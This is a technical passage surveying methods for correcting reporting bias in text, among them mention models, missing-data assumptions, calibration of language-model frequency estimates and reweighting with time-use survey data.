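The more serious problem is that six o'clock appears nowhere in the sentence about Emma. The answer comes from what the model already associates with coming home, so it may carry the same reporting bias that the extraction was meant to correct. Gordon and Schubert's patterns were crude, but each of their results came from sentences that people could look up and count.

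Models also tend to leave out ordinary facts. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, had two models list everything that 30 sentences stated or implied, then check their own inferences. On sentences about social situations, readers rejected fewer than 5% of the final facts but added many more. For a typical sentence, Mistral Large 2 produced 9 facts and its readers added 13. Many of the additions were preconditions and consequences, which people usually leave unstated. The self-check made the omissions worse because it was too strict. In one comparison, Mistral marked 22.5% of the facts as wrong, while readers marked only 7%. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less strict.

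Some researchers now question a language model directly instead of working from text. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, asked GPT-4o for everyday practices in five countries, written as if–then steps. Local raters judged between 71% and 97% of the steps correct. For China, Egypt, Japan and Indonesia, the English versions were more often correct than those in the local language. Raters counted a step as correct if one action sensibly led to the other, so a correct step may still describe something people rarely do.

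In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the closest modern equivalent, for norms, of a system that learns from "he left without paying." They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write scenes in which somebody broke each of 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. For 340 of the norms, it also wrote a scene in which somebody followed the norm and one in which nobody had acted yet. They then trained a small model to name the norm behind each scene and pass it to a second model, which answered users' questions. On one test, 77% of the answers reflected a relevant norm, compared with 73% when the small model had no such training and 84% when Claude Opus 5.5 supplied the norms. But when the trained model supplied them, 53% of the claims about norms in the answers matched the reference, compared with 49% with Opus. In a smaller check by human raters, the untrained model, given three examples,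 did slightly better than the trained one. These scores don't measure how many people follow the norms.

Language models have thus largely replaced the patterns for working out what a sentence implies, but not as evidence of what people expect. A sensible way to combine the two is to have a model find the sentences and quote the words that support each inference, then to count the distinct sources. Asking the model the same question without the passage also helps, because if the answer is still "6PM", the passage contributed nothing to it.

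## Modelling what writers and annotators leave out

A mention model lets a system learn from what writers leave out as well as from what they write. If a critic describes a dinner in detail but doesn't mention the bill, the critic probably paid it. To put a probability on such a guess, one has to estimate how likely a writer is to leave something out if it happened and if it didn't.

### When omissions do no harm

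Statisticians face the same problem when people skip survey questions. The usual remedies assume that the data are "missing at random", which means that the chance that a value is missing may depend on other things the researcher has recorded but, once those are accounted for, not on the missing value itself.

Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, explain what "missing at random" means with a study of obesity in a school. School records give every student's age and gender, but some students don't reveal their weight. If a few lose their questionnaires by accident, the rest are still a fair sample. If older teenagers refuse out of rebelliousness, the data are still missing at random. The researchers can work out the obesity rate at each age from the students who answered, then combine the rates in proportion to the number of students of each age. But if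 obese students stay silent out of embarrassment, the rate comes out too low at every age, and the researchers can't tell from the answers by how much.

Writers leave out a norm because someone followed it, so reporting bias usually resembles the case of the embarrassed students. The missing cases are also harder to identify in text, because the school knows which students didn't answer, but no collection of text lists the customers who paid and weren't mentioned. Donald Rubin, the statistician who defined "missing at random" in 1976, advised researchers to model the process that causes data to be missing, which a mention model does for text.

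### A norm that people keep 95% of the time

Suppose that people keep a norm in 95% of cases. Somebody reports 1% of the cases in which they keep it and 50% of the cases in which they break it. Out of 10,000 cases, this gives:

| | Norm kept | Norm broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 95 | 250 | 345 |
| Not reported | 9,405 | 250 | 9,655 |
| All cases | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

Violations make up 250 of the 345 reports, or about 72%. Anyone who treated the reports as a fair sample would conclude that people keep the norm only 28% of the time. Dividing each count by its mention probability recovers the true counts, which are 95 / 0.01 = 9,500 cases where people kept the norm and 250 / 0.5 = 500 violations.

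The unreported cases look very different. People kept the norm in 9,405 of 9,655, so silence about a case implies compliance with a probability of about 0.97. Most of that comes from the 95% base rate. What silence itself adds is easier to see with odds:

odds of a violation after silence = odds before × (1 − mention probability if broken) / (1 − mention probability if kept)

= 1/19 × 0.50 / 0.99 ≈ 1/38

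Silence halves the odds of a violation only because writers report half of all violations. If they reported 2% of violations and 0.04% of cases of compliance, violations would still make up 72% of the reports. But silence would raise the probability of compliance only from 95.0% to 95.1%. Writers report few everyday violations, so their silence is usually weak evidence of compliance.

In *Learning From What You Don't Observe*, Peot and Shachter (2013) use the same calculation in programs that diagnose illness. A patient who answers "What is bothering you?" by describing a rash probably has no severe headache, or they would have mentioned it. Their answer to "Do you have a rash?" would provide no such evidence about a headache. In one of their examples, patients comment on a rash 95% of the time if they have one and 19% if they don't, so silence reduces the odds of a rash to about a sixteenth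 of what they were. For norms too, silence is evidence only if the writer had a reason to raise the subject. A restaurant review that doesn't mention an unpaid bill is weak evidence that people paid, while a recipe that doesn't mention one is no evidence of it.

### The same reports fit many rates

The example started from the true rate and the mention probabilities, which in practice nobody knows. Suppose we know only that 10,000 cases produced 95 reports of the norm being kept and 250 of it being broken. Every row of this table fits those figures exactly:

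| True rate of compliance | Mention probability if kept | Mention probability if broken | Compliance among unreported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.010 | 0.50 | 97% |
| 80% | 0.012 | 0.125 | 82% |
| 50% | 0.019 | 0.050 | 51% |
| 10% | 0.095 | 0.028 | 9% |

The identification problem is that mentions alone do not determine both the true frequency and the mention probability. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (Weng and Engelhard, 2026) describes this problem in medicine, where a patient without a diagnosis may be healthy or may have a condition that doctors have not found yet. The calculation uses only the product of the probability of having the condition and the probability of getting the diagnosis, so the model fits the records equally well if one doubles the first and halves the second, or swaps the two.

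More data of the same kind doesn't help, and neither does a better fit. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves a related result. For any model in which missing values influence their own chance of being missing, some missing-at-random model fits the observed data exactly as well but makes different predictions about the missing values.

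Compliance can't exceed 97.5%, because the reports show that 250 of the 10,000 cases were violations. If we also assume that writers are at least as likely to report a violation as compliance, then compliance can't be below 28%, its share of the reports. Any figure between 28% and 97.5% is still possible, even though we know the total number of cases, which we can seldom learn from text. To narrow the range, we need either outside information, such as a survey, or a stronger assumption about writers.

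### Taking the assumption from Grice

Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues (2011), in *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions*, assumed that writers omit what readers can infer and mention whatever readers would otherwise get wrong. A report that Denver beat Kansas City need not add that Kansas City lost. But a report about a man born in Egypt will say that he is Canadian, because readers would otherwise assume he was Egyptian. The program turns these ideas into logical rules. For citizenship, they are roughly:

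| Idea | Rule |
|---|---|
| Knowledge shared by writer and reader | If a person was born in a country, they are a citizen of it. |
| Writers mention true facts. | If a person is a citizen of a country, the text says so. |
| Writers do not lie. | If the text says that a person is a citizen of a country, they are. |
| Writers omit what readers can infer. | If the text gives the birthplace and the person is a citizen of that country, it does not give the citizenship. |
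| Writers prevent false inferences. | If the text gives the birthplace and the person is a citizen of another country, it gives the citizenship. |

These rules conflict and have exceptions, so each has a weight. The program considers possible worlds, each of which specifies what is true and what the text mentions:

P(world) ∝ exp(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies, counted once for every case)

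A rule with a weight of 0.7, for example, makes a world about twice as probable as an otherwise identical world that breaks the rule once. The program can see the mentions but knows neither the hidden facts nor the weights, so it estimates them in turn, a method known as expectation maximisation:

1. Propose rules about the world from facts that appear together in the same articles, keep the best supported ones, and add the matching rules about mentions.
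2. Use the current weights to estimate which unmentioned facts are true.
3. Treat those estimates as data, and adjust the weights to make the data as probable as possible. This pushes the weights of useless rules towards zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights settle, which took two or three rounds on real news stories.

For football, the researchers ran an information extraction system on 1,000 news documents. The output had many errors, such as games with more than two teams, and 56 distinct games remained for training after cleaning. For testing, the researchers extracted 55 games by hand from stories about the 2010 season. Nearly all of these stories named either the winner or the loser, and none named both. Most also omitted which team was at home. No rule can infer that, so the researchers counted only the games that could be reconstructed with the correct rules. The program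 recovered all of them, while a version that assumed facts were missing at random recovered half.

The other two tests used 182 articles that mentioned people's citizenship or birthplace and 41 stories about ships hijacked by Somali pirates. The table shows the probability that each version gave to the answer the researchers considered correct.

| Missing fact | With the maxims | Missing at random |
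|---|---|---|
| Person's citizenship | 1.000 | 0.969 |
| Person's birthplace | 1.000 | 0.565 |
| Country of the ship's owner | 1.000 | 0.459 |
| Country of the ship's flag | 1.000 | 0.519 |

Omission can greatly distort a frequency, as the stories about ships show. Sixteen stories gave both the owner's country and the flag, and the two differed in 14 of them. An estimate from these stories alone would be that a ship's flag matches its owner's country only 12.5% of the time. But if the other 25 stories gave only one country because the two were the same, the flag matched for 27 of the 41 ships, or 66%.

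The whole result depends on that "if". A reporter who could not find out who owned the ship would also have named only one country. Sorower and colleagues describe no outside check on the ships' owners or the people's birthplaces, so probabilities of 1.000 may show only that the program applies the maxim without exception. The citizenship articles suggest that writers do make exceptions. They gave a person's birthplace and citizenship together only six times, and in four of those the country was the same, which goes against the maxim. The results show that the method can work, but the samples are too small to show how often it would.

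The researchers also tested the program on simulated stories, for which they knew every answer. In the hardest version, the stories mentioned only 42% of the facts, and no story was complete. The program still got 85% of individual facts right and reconstructed 41% of the games in full. However, it learned that the home team always wins. Anyone applying the method to norms should watch for rules like this, because turning "usually" into "always" loses the frequency they want to measure.

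### Do writers avoid repeating themselves?

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that if writers strictly followed a version of Grice's maxims, one could tell which sentences follow from which just by how often they appear together. For example, such a writer would have no reason to add "I have a cat" after "I have two cats".

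Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) then tried this with real language models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* and found that the signal was usually reversed. On general collections of sentence pairs, a sentence was more likely to come next if the previous one implied it. They also searched six kinds of text for sentences already implied by the five before them. The rate ranged from about 1 in 420 on Wikipedia to 1 in 53 in a collection of news articles, whereas they estimated that a strictly Gricean writer would produce fewer than 1 in 20,000. The most common reasons were repetition, often for emphasis, and summing up. For example, a diner who had complained about finding a lemon in a beer went on to stress that it was not an orange.

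Writers tend to omit the obvious, but there are many exceptions. A weighted rule can in principle allow for these exceptions, but 41 news stories are too few to estimate how much it should allow for them. The exceptions may also matter more for norms than for football scores, because a writer who wants to praise somebody's honesty will mention it even if it is obvious.

### Separating what is there from what is worth saying

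Misra and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in captions and tags, which leave out much of what photographs show. They used the fuller formula given earlier, which separates presence from mention, but estimated its terms for each image individually. One classifier estimates whether something is in the image, and another estimates whether people would mention it. Both branch off from the same neural network and train together. Without a list of what each photograph contains, training adjusts both classifiers until their combined output predicts the words people used. If a fence is clearly visible but nobody mentions it, the network can keep its estimate of presence high and lower its estimate of a mention. It learned, for example, that people mention a fence between a person and a bear but ignore one at a soccer match.

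Nothing in this procedure forces the classifiers to divide the work correctly. The first could learn to ignore fences at soccer matches, and the combined predictions would be just as good. The researchers therefore fixed the second classifier for the first half of training so that "mentioned" and "present" meant the same thing, then let it vary. This assumes that mentions are a good first guess at what is present. The main version also applied the first classifier to small regions of the image and the second to a summary of the whole scene. This probably encouraged the right division, though neither choice guarantees it.

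The main experiments used COCO, a collection of photographs with five captions each. The researchers trained the network on about 80,000 of these photographs to predict the 1,000 most common caption words. They also used 75,000 photographs from the sharing site Flickr, with the tags users added. The scores below are mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the right images above the wrong ones for each word. A perfect ranking scores 100.

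| What the model had to predict | Ordinary classifier | Estimate of presence | Estimate of a mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in COCO captions | 34.0 | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| Objects actually in COCO images | 63.7 | 66.8 | 66.5 |
| Tags on Flickr | 5.7 | 9.8 | 11.2 |

The middle row tests the correction best, because COCO also has separate labels for 73 of the objects, whether or not a caption mentions them. A network trained directly on those labels scored 76.3, so the mention model closed about a quarter of the gap. The estimate of presence was hardly better than the estimate of a mention, perhaps because people seldom omit these objects when they are large. The Flickr score nearly doubled, but users' own tags served as the correct answers, so the model got better at predicting tags, not necessarily at recognising what is in a picture.

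Two controls suggest that the gains on captions came from the mention model. Adding the same number of parameters without splitting the task gave no improvement, and a mention classifier that ignored the image gave almost none. Whether people mention an object therefore depends on the scene as well as the object. Kamath and colleagues found that it also depends on the instructions annotators receive, so a model fitted to one set of captions may not suit another.

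For estimating base rates, the bigger limitation is the measure. Average precision, like a rank correlation, depends only on the order of the estimates, so halving every estimate of presence would leave the score unchanged. The identification problem produces this kind of error, and these results cannot rule it out.

### Other ways to pin down the mention probability

Computer scientists call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data, where "positive" means that somebody has recorded the fact. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys the assumptions that make it solvable. The crudest is the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever nobody recorded as false. In the worked example, this fails badly when applied to compliance, because it implies that people kept the norm in only 95 of 10,000 cases. Applied to violations, it gives a compliance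 rate of 97.5%, which is close to the true rate, but it still misses half of the violations.

Another common assumption is that the mention probability is the same for every case of a given kind. We can then compare cases without knowing the probability. Under this assumption, if one garage gets four times as many complaints about littering as another with the same number of visitors, it has four times as much littering. The assumption fails if people complain more readily about litter on a clean floor.

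To estimate actual rates, one can find a group of cases in which the fact is certainly true. The mention probability is the share of those cases in which writers mention the fact. For example, if a restaurant takes payment before serving, all its customers have paid, so the share of its reviews that mention paying gives the mention probability. This estimate applies to other restaurants only if their reviewers are equally likely to mention paying when they have paid. They may be less likely to, because paying in advance may be unusual enough to mention.

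A less restrictive approach lets the mention probability vary, but only with a few known features. A study of norms might assume, for instance, that the chance of a report depends only on how many journalists work in a town. Weng and Engelhard tested this approach on 4,000 simulated patients. Their model failed completely when it could use every feature to predict both illness and diagnosis. It did nearly as well as a model trained on the true answers when the diagnosis part could use only the features that affected diagnosis. The researchers knew which features those were because they had written the simulation.

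Even under a sound assumption, a small error in a low mention probability can cause a large error in the estimated count. In the worked example, estimating the mention probability for violations as 0.49 instead of 0.50 raises the estimated number of violations from 500 to 510. For kept norms, an estimate of 0.005 instead of 0.01 doubles the number from 9,500 to 19,000. *PUe* (2026), which weights records by the inverse of their estimated mention probability, warns that the bias can become large when a wrong estimate is close to zero. Its method rescales the weights and discourages the network from giving recorded items a probability near one and the rest a probability near zero. These steps make the estimates more stable, but they cannot supply the missing information about how often people mention ordinary acts.

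### Filling in what training text omits

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, train language models with a method similar to the alternating procedure that Sorower and colleagues used. They treat web text as the compressed result of a longer train of thought. They use one language model to write out the background knowledge and reasoning that the writer of each passage left unstated, then train a second model on the passages together with these additions.

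In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote the additions for a collection of mathematical web pages, and a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on the pages with these additions. The smaller model solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions, compared with 5.7% after training on the original pages alone. Training on rewritten pages that spelled out the reasoning gave 19.4%. In later experiments, the small model wrote its own additions, trained on them, and wrote better ones, improving over at least three rounds.

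Ruan and colleagues' method also assumes that a language model already has a good idea of what the writer left out. This is often reasonable in mathematics, where a missing step has to fit the steps around it, but the surrounding text offers no such check on how often events happen. A model trained on text in which diners often leave without paying could fill the gaps with more diners who don't pay, and each further round of training could reinforce the mistake. Ruan and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, not on how often events happen. Using it for that would require giving the model real frequencies from outside the text.

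## Calibrating estimates of how often events happen

The identification problem disappears for events whose real frequency somebody has measured. If official records show how often cars crash and a search shows how often people write about car crashes, dividing the second figure by the first gives the mentions per crash. Calibration uses such events as anchors. It learns a correction from them and applies it to events that nobody has measured. The estimate that needs correcting can be a count from text or a language model's answer to a direct question. The procedure has five steps:

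1. Choose anchors with reliable rates, all in the same unit. Official statistics cover deaths, crimes and accidents, and time-use surveys cover daily routines, such as the average of 578 minutes a day for sleep and personal care that *XChoice* (2026) takes from an American survey.
2. Estimate every anchor in the same way, with the same search pattern or the same wording of the question.
3. Use some of the anchors to fit a map from the estimates to the known rates.
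4. Apply the map to the remaining anchors and compare the results with their known rates.
5. If the map passes this test, apply it to the events of interest.

For probabilities, a common map is Platt scaling, which has two parameters:

log odds(corrected) = a + b × log odds(estimate)

Changing a shifts every estimate up or down, and changing b spreads them out or draws them together. Suppose a model estimates that 20% of drivers signal before changing lanes and 50% of diners leave a tip, while observers find the true figures are 50% and 80%. In both cases the true odds are four times the estimated odds, so b is 1 and a is the logarithm of 4. If the model also estimates that 60% of borrowers return their books on time, the map turns odds of 1.5 into odds of 6, or 86%.

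That answer is right only if the model underestimates book returns by the same factor as signals and tips. When the estimates come straight from text, this assumes that writers favor violations over compliance equally strongly for every norm. Two anchors aren't enough to test that assumption, because a map with two parameters fits almost any two points exactly.

In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), recent models forecast whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. The models' average forecasts ranged from 65.8% for Claude to 71.4% for GPT-5.5, below the actual completion rate of 75.4%. The study used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the trial was completed, 0 if not), so lower is better. DeepSeek, which answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, scored 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from forecasting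 the base rate for every trial. Platt scaling improved DeepSeek's score to 0.148.

Even so, the corrected DeepSeek did worse than Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini without any correction (0.101 to 0.130). Platt scaling with a positive b preserves the order of the estimates, so it can make overconfident forecasts more moderate but can't fix mistakes about which trials are more likely to finish. Over six runs on 150 trials, DeepSeek's forecasts for 21% of the trials also jumped between 0 and 100. With a model this unstable, it is sensible to average several runs before fitting a map.

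### When the order is wrong

The crash figures from Gordon and Van Durme, mentioned earlier, show how badly an order-preserving map can fail. The last column of this table shows their web counts divided by the number of crashes.

| Vehicle | Crashes in 2006 | Web mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

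Plane crashes get more mentions than motorcycle crashes, but motorcycles crash about 1,200 times as often. A map that preserves order can't put motorcycles ahead, so at best it gives both the same corrected figure. On a logarithmic scale, the best compromise is about 2,900 crashes each, which is 35 times too low for motorcycles and 35 times too high for planes. Adding more anchors would not remove this error.

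The ratios are only illustrative because the crashes all happened in one year, while the web pages, collected around 2006, were written over several years and may describe much older crashes. But if the pages covered ten years of crashes at a steady rate, all three ratios would fall by the same factor, and a plane crash would still get about 2,700 times as many mentions as a motorcycle crash.

A better correction needs another variable that explains why people write so much about plane crashes. One possibility is newsworthiness:

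log(frequency) = a + b × log(mentions) − c × newsworthiness

This model has three parameters and the table has only three kinds of crash, so it would normally fit perfectly whether or not it was right. Estimating c would take dozens of kinds of event, and testing the result would take more. Newsworthiness is also hard to measure independently of how often an event happens, because rarity is part of what makes an event newsworthy. Someone who rates plane crashes as newsworthy may be partly reporting a belief that they are rare. The typical number of deaths per event would be a safer measure, since people can often estimate it without knowing how often the event happens. For norms, the equivalent might be how much harm a violation causes.

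### People's ratings as anchors

Governments count crashes and murders, but nobody keeps official figures on how many people return a borrowed pen. Asking people how common such everyday conduct is would be a risky way to get anchors, because people can misjudge frequencies systematically. In the classic study *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), people estimated how many Americans die from various causes. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, and they overestimated dramatic causes such as homicide relative to less dramatic ones such as diabetes. *CogBias* cites later work by the same group that found similar overestimates for memorable hazards, including plane crashes, and linked people's perception of risk to media coverage.

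If people only pulled their estimates towards the middle, the events would still be in the right order, and a map with b above 1 could spread the estimates out again. But people also overestimate whatever the news covers, which changes the order, as in the crash table, and such a map cannot restore it. Ratings are safer to use if the same people also judge some events with known rates, so that their errors can be measured and corrected first.

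### Learning durations and frequencies from news

When the rates are unknown, one can still use what is known about time. In *Temporal Common Sense Acquisition with Minimal Supervision*, Zhou, Ning and colleagues (2020) trained a version of BERT to estimate how long events last, how often they happen and when they typically happen. Like Gordon and Schubert's frequency buckets, their method starts with time phrases in text, but it trains a model on them instead of counting them. The model can use the rest of the sentence in its estimates, for example to predict that taking a vacation lasts longer than taking a walk.

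The researchers extracted 25 million examples from a large news archive and used 4.3 million of them for training. Each example consists of an event, a kind of information and a value. The program extracts a duration in hours from "Jack rested for 2 hours before the speech". It converts "four times per week" to once every 1.75 days and records the frequency as "days". It then deletes the time phrase from the sentence, and the model learns to predict the missing value.

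Reporting bias affects these examples too. People seldom write that they opened a door in three seconds, but they may well write that it took them an hour. The method has several features meant to deal with this and with the nature of time:

- **Joint learning.** One model learns all the kinds of information together, so that evidence of one kind can help with another. People who mention going to work often name a day of the week, for example, which hints at how often they go.
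- **Upper bounds.** If somebody opened a door during a fire alarm, opening it took no longer than the alarm. If the police surrounded a city "yesterday", the program takes a day as the upper limit.
- **Soft labels.** Durations fall into nine units, from seconds to centuries. The model gets partial credit for nearby units, depending on their distance on a logarithmic scale. When the text says "hours", the formula gives days 73% as much weight as hours, minutes 59% and years 8%.
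- **Reweighting.** Among the extracted durations, "seconds" appeared about a tenth as often as "years", so the researchers adjusted the weights to stop the common units from dominating.

Anyone reusing the soft labels should check the last step of the published formula. It passes the weights through a softmax, a function that turns numbers into probabilities. Because the weights are all below 0.1, the softmax would make the nine units almost equally likely. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights would keep the intended proportions.

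The table shows how many units, on average, the models' best guesses were from the right answer. An answer of "minutes" instead of "hours" counts as an error of 1. The first two columns come from a different collection of news, and the third comes from a separate dataset of event durations.

| Model | Duration (news) | Frequency (news) | Duration (second dataset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.33 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
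| BERT, simple training on the same examples | 1.21 | 1.45 | 2.06 |
| Full method | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Without reweighting | 0.84 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| Without soft labels | 0.77 | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| Without upper bounds and event comparisons | 0.77 | 1.28 | 1.51 |

The full method reduced BERT's error by an average of 19% across all the kinds of information tested. The upper bounds addressed reporting bias most directly, but removing them along with the comparisons between events hardly changed the duration scores. Reweighting had a larger effect. However, the researchers had chosen the news test so that every unit was about equally common, which favors a model trained to treat the units more equally. The tests were also small, with 300 news events shared among six columns of results and 142 events in the second dataset.

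The news test also didn't use measured durations or frequencies. The right answer was the one in the news sentence, as long as one annotator considered it among the most likely quarter of the options. This removed most of the strange cases, but it meant the model was tested against people's beliefs about what is typical. Gains on other tests varied. Zhou and colleagues' model was better than BERT at judging whether an event lasts more or less than a day (82% against 74%). On MC-TACO, a set of questions about time, it raised the share of duration questions with every option marked correctly only from 33.4% to 34.6%, and the share of frequency questions from 43.3% to 45.1%.

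In *AcTED*, Virgo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) took a simpler approach to duration. For each event, they collected 50 sentences from Wikipedia, used a model to predict the duration in each, and chose the most common unit. For some events, the predictions had two peaks. Playing music, for instance, takes minutes or hours on one occasion but can go on for years as a habit. Crowdworkers accepted 93% of the durations for single occasions and 77% of those for habits. Choosing the most common unit works if the model's mistakes differ from sentence to sentence, but it gives the wrong unit if most of the sentences mislead the model in the same direction.

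### How well current models estimate base rates

Later models can give numerical estimates directly. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about personality, health and jobs, such as what percentage of Americans have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The researchers chose statistics that published sources don't state outright, and computed the right answers from surveys and other datasets. For each question, the model gave an estimate and a range meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true value.

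Accuracy depended mostly on the model. The typical error was about 23% of the true value for Claude Opus 4.5, 16% to 21% for Gemini 3 Pro, and about 90% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. All of them were far too confident. Their 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time.

The errors on an American health survey were also lopsided. The models' median estimate was 18%, while the true median was 40%. When fewer than 20% of people had a condition, the models nearly always beat a fixed guess of 50%, but any low guess would have done so. When more than half of people had it, they beat the fixed guess just 58% of the time. Hobor and colleagues concluded that models give low figures when unsure. We would expect this pattern if text underreports common conditions, but the study did not test that explanation.

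Correcting such an error takes more than multiplying the odds by a single factor. Moving the median from 18% to 40% means multiplying the odds by about three, which would also raise a correct estimate for a condition that affects 5% of people to 14%. The calibration map therefore needs anchors at both ends of the scale.

Hobor and colleagues used conformal prediction to correct the model's confidence instead. On 30% of the questions, they measured each estimate's error relative to the width of the model's own range. They then widened the ranges on the other 70% by enough to cover nearly all errors of that relative size. For most groups of questions, the widened ranges contained the truth close to the intended 95% of the time. The study describes the ranges as two to five times wider, but its formula applies that multiplier on each side, which makes them four to ten times as wide. A range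 of 35% to 45% would become at least 20% to 60%. The method doesn't change the estimate in the middle, so it makes the model's stated uncertainty more accurate but doesn't remove any reporting bias.

*OpenEstimate* measured accuracy by comparing models' estimates with estimates from small samples of real data, using 178 questions about jobs, company finance and health. A model's estimate was about as accurate as one based on five records, such as the data on five patients, so even a small survey can improve it considerably. o4-mini came closer to the truth than a sample of five in 37% of comparisons about jobs, 51% about finance and 74% about health. A sample of 30 was usually closer than the model on jobs and health. Starting from the model's estimate and updating it with real records gave a better result than the records alone in 50% to 82% of comparisons, depending on the subject and the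 number of records.

The models in *OpenEstimate* tended to overestimate in all three subjects. Hobor and colleagues, however, found estimates that were too low on questions from the same survey program that *OpenEstimate* used for its health questions. The two sets of questions differed, and many in *OpenEstimate* asked for averages, such as average body weight. A correction fitted to one set of questions may therefore move estimates for another set in the wrong direction. Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more accurate, but the cancer-trial forecasts from November 2026 were still too low on average.

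### Prompting, fine-tuning or retrieval

Fine-tuning on known rates has the best results of the three methods, but the evidence is about opinions. None of these studies compared all three methods on the same questions about behavior.

Apart from asking for a probability, changes to the prompt have helped least. *OpenEstimate* tried different instructions and ways of asking for the estimate, but none made a meaningful difference. More reasoning did not reliably help in that study or in the one by Hobor and colleagues.

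A more promising change is to ask the model only for comparisons. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) estimates how long workers spend on each part of their jobs, taking the frequency of each task from an official survey. When the researchers asked a model directly how long each task takes, the answers added up to more hours than people work in a week. They therefore asked the model which task in every pair takes longer, and calculated durations that fitted its answers. The order of the durations comes from the model, and most of the scale comes from the official data. The method would fail if the model ranked tasks in the wrong order, as happens when plane and motorcycle crashes are ranked by how often the web mentions them.

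How well fine-tuning works depends on the form of the data. Plečko and colleagues drew people at random from two American surveys, had a model write a short story about each, and fine-tuned two small models on 2,500 stories per survey. The stories mentioned drug use, illness and other facts at their true rates. But neither model improved on any of the 33 tasks, from either survey, that asked for probabilities involving several personal characteristics. On simpler questions from the drug survey, one model improved on six of ten tasks and the other on three. Training on text with the right frequencies therefore did not reliably teach the models to state those frequencies, although larger models or more stories might have produced a clearer gain.

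Training on the rates themselves has worked better. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) fine-tuned models to predict how different groups of Americans divide their answers to opinion questions. Compared with the best alternatives, this reduced the error by 32% to 46% on new topics and by 39% to 42% on questions from a different family of surveys. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) also found that fine-tuning helped, but new questions were harder for the models than new countries. New questions are the more important test for correcting reporting bias, because the conduct whose rate we need to estimate is usually not covered by any survey.

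Retrieval is best when somebody has published the exact figure. Otherwise, searching the web can do harm. In a small test by Hobor and colleagues, with 25 questions per dataset, web search made the estimates worse overall, raising the median error by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2, the least accurate of the four models compared, seemed to improve, but the difference could have been due to chance. Search may make estimates worse because looking for an unpublished statistic turns up a similar one for a different group or year, and the model relies on it too heavily.

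Retrieving from the survey records gives more control. Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, had models predict some respondents' answers from the records of others, using a survey of 946 Florida residents about their preparations for Hurricane Milton. When they organized the retrieved information by a theory of why people protect themselves, the average error was 0.99 points on the answer scale, compared with 1.10 when the model received the most similar records. But they also found that large errors in different groups cancel out in the average. The models' predictions were consistently too low for people with several disadvantages, such as a low income and a disability.

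## Reweighting text with time-use and survey data

Unlike calibration, which corrects the estimates derived from a text, reweighting adjusts the training text by counting passages about under-reported activities more and passages about over-reported ones less. It therefore needs a reference distribution that covers all of daily life, not just the known rates for a few separate events that calibration can use. The best candidates for this distribution are time diaries, in which people account for everything they did in a day.

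### How a time diary works

The standard American source of time-use data is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). In 2025, interviewers telephoned about 6,100 people aged 15 or over, once each, and asked them to go through the previous day in order, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., and say how long each activity lasted. Coders then gave each activity a six-digit code within one of 17 broad categories. The survey is a form of elicitation because people have to fill in the hours between the events they would normally mention. Hardly anyone writes about having slept, but sleep is the largest item in the results, at 9.03 hours a day.

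Diaries also have gaps. When people do two things at once, the survey usually records only the main one. Childcare is an exception, recorded even when it isn't the main activity. Adults living with a child under 13 spend 5.1 hours a day looking after a child while mainly doing something else, so recording only main activities can hide a lot of time. People can also forget part of the day or decline to describe it, and those who never answer the phone may spend their time differently from those who do.

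The survey weights its diaries because half of them cover Saturdays and Sundays, which make up only two-sevenths of the week. Interviewers assign the diaries this way to get enough data on weekends. Ignoring other adjustments, each weekend diary should count 0.57 times (2/7 divided by 1/2) and each weekday diary 1.43 times. Reweighting text likewise divides the true share by the share in the sample.

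### From diaries to weights

1. Sort the text by activity, using the survey's own rules. In the American survey, making breakfast for a son counts as a household activity and watching television with him counts as leisure. Text about no daily activity, such as a physics article, can keep a weight of 1 and stay out of the comparison.
2. Compare each activity's share of the remaining text with its share of the day. The text shares can be in words or in passages, as long as the weights apply to the same unit.
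3. Divide the target share by the text share to get the weight for each class.
4. Adjust to any other known totals, such as the ages of the writers.
5. Cap extreme weights.
6. Train on the result, either by drawing passages in proportion to their weights or by multiplying each passage's effect on the model by its weight.

Classification errors do the most damage in small classes. Suppose 5% of the text is about sleep and 45% is about work, and the classifier mistakes 2% of the work passages for sleep, perhaps because they mention being tired. About 15% of the "sleep" class is then about work, and those passages get the large weight meant for passages about sleep.

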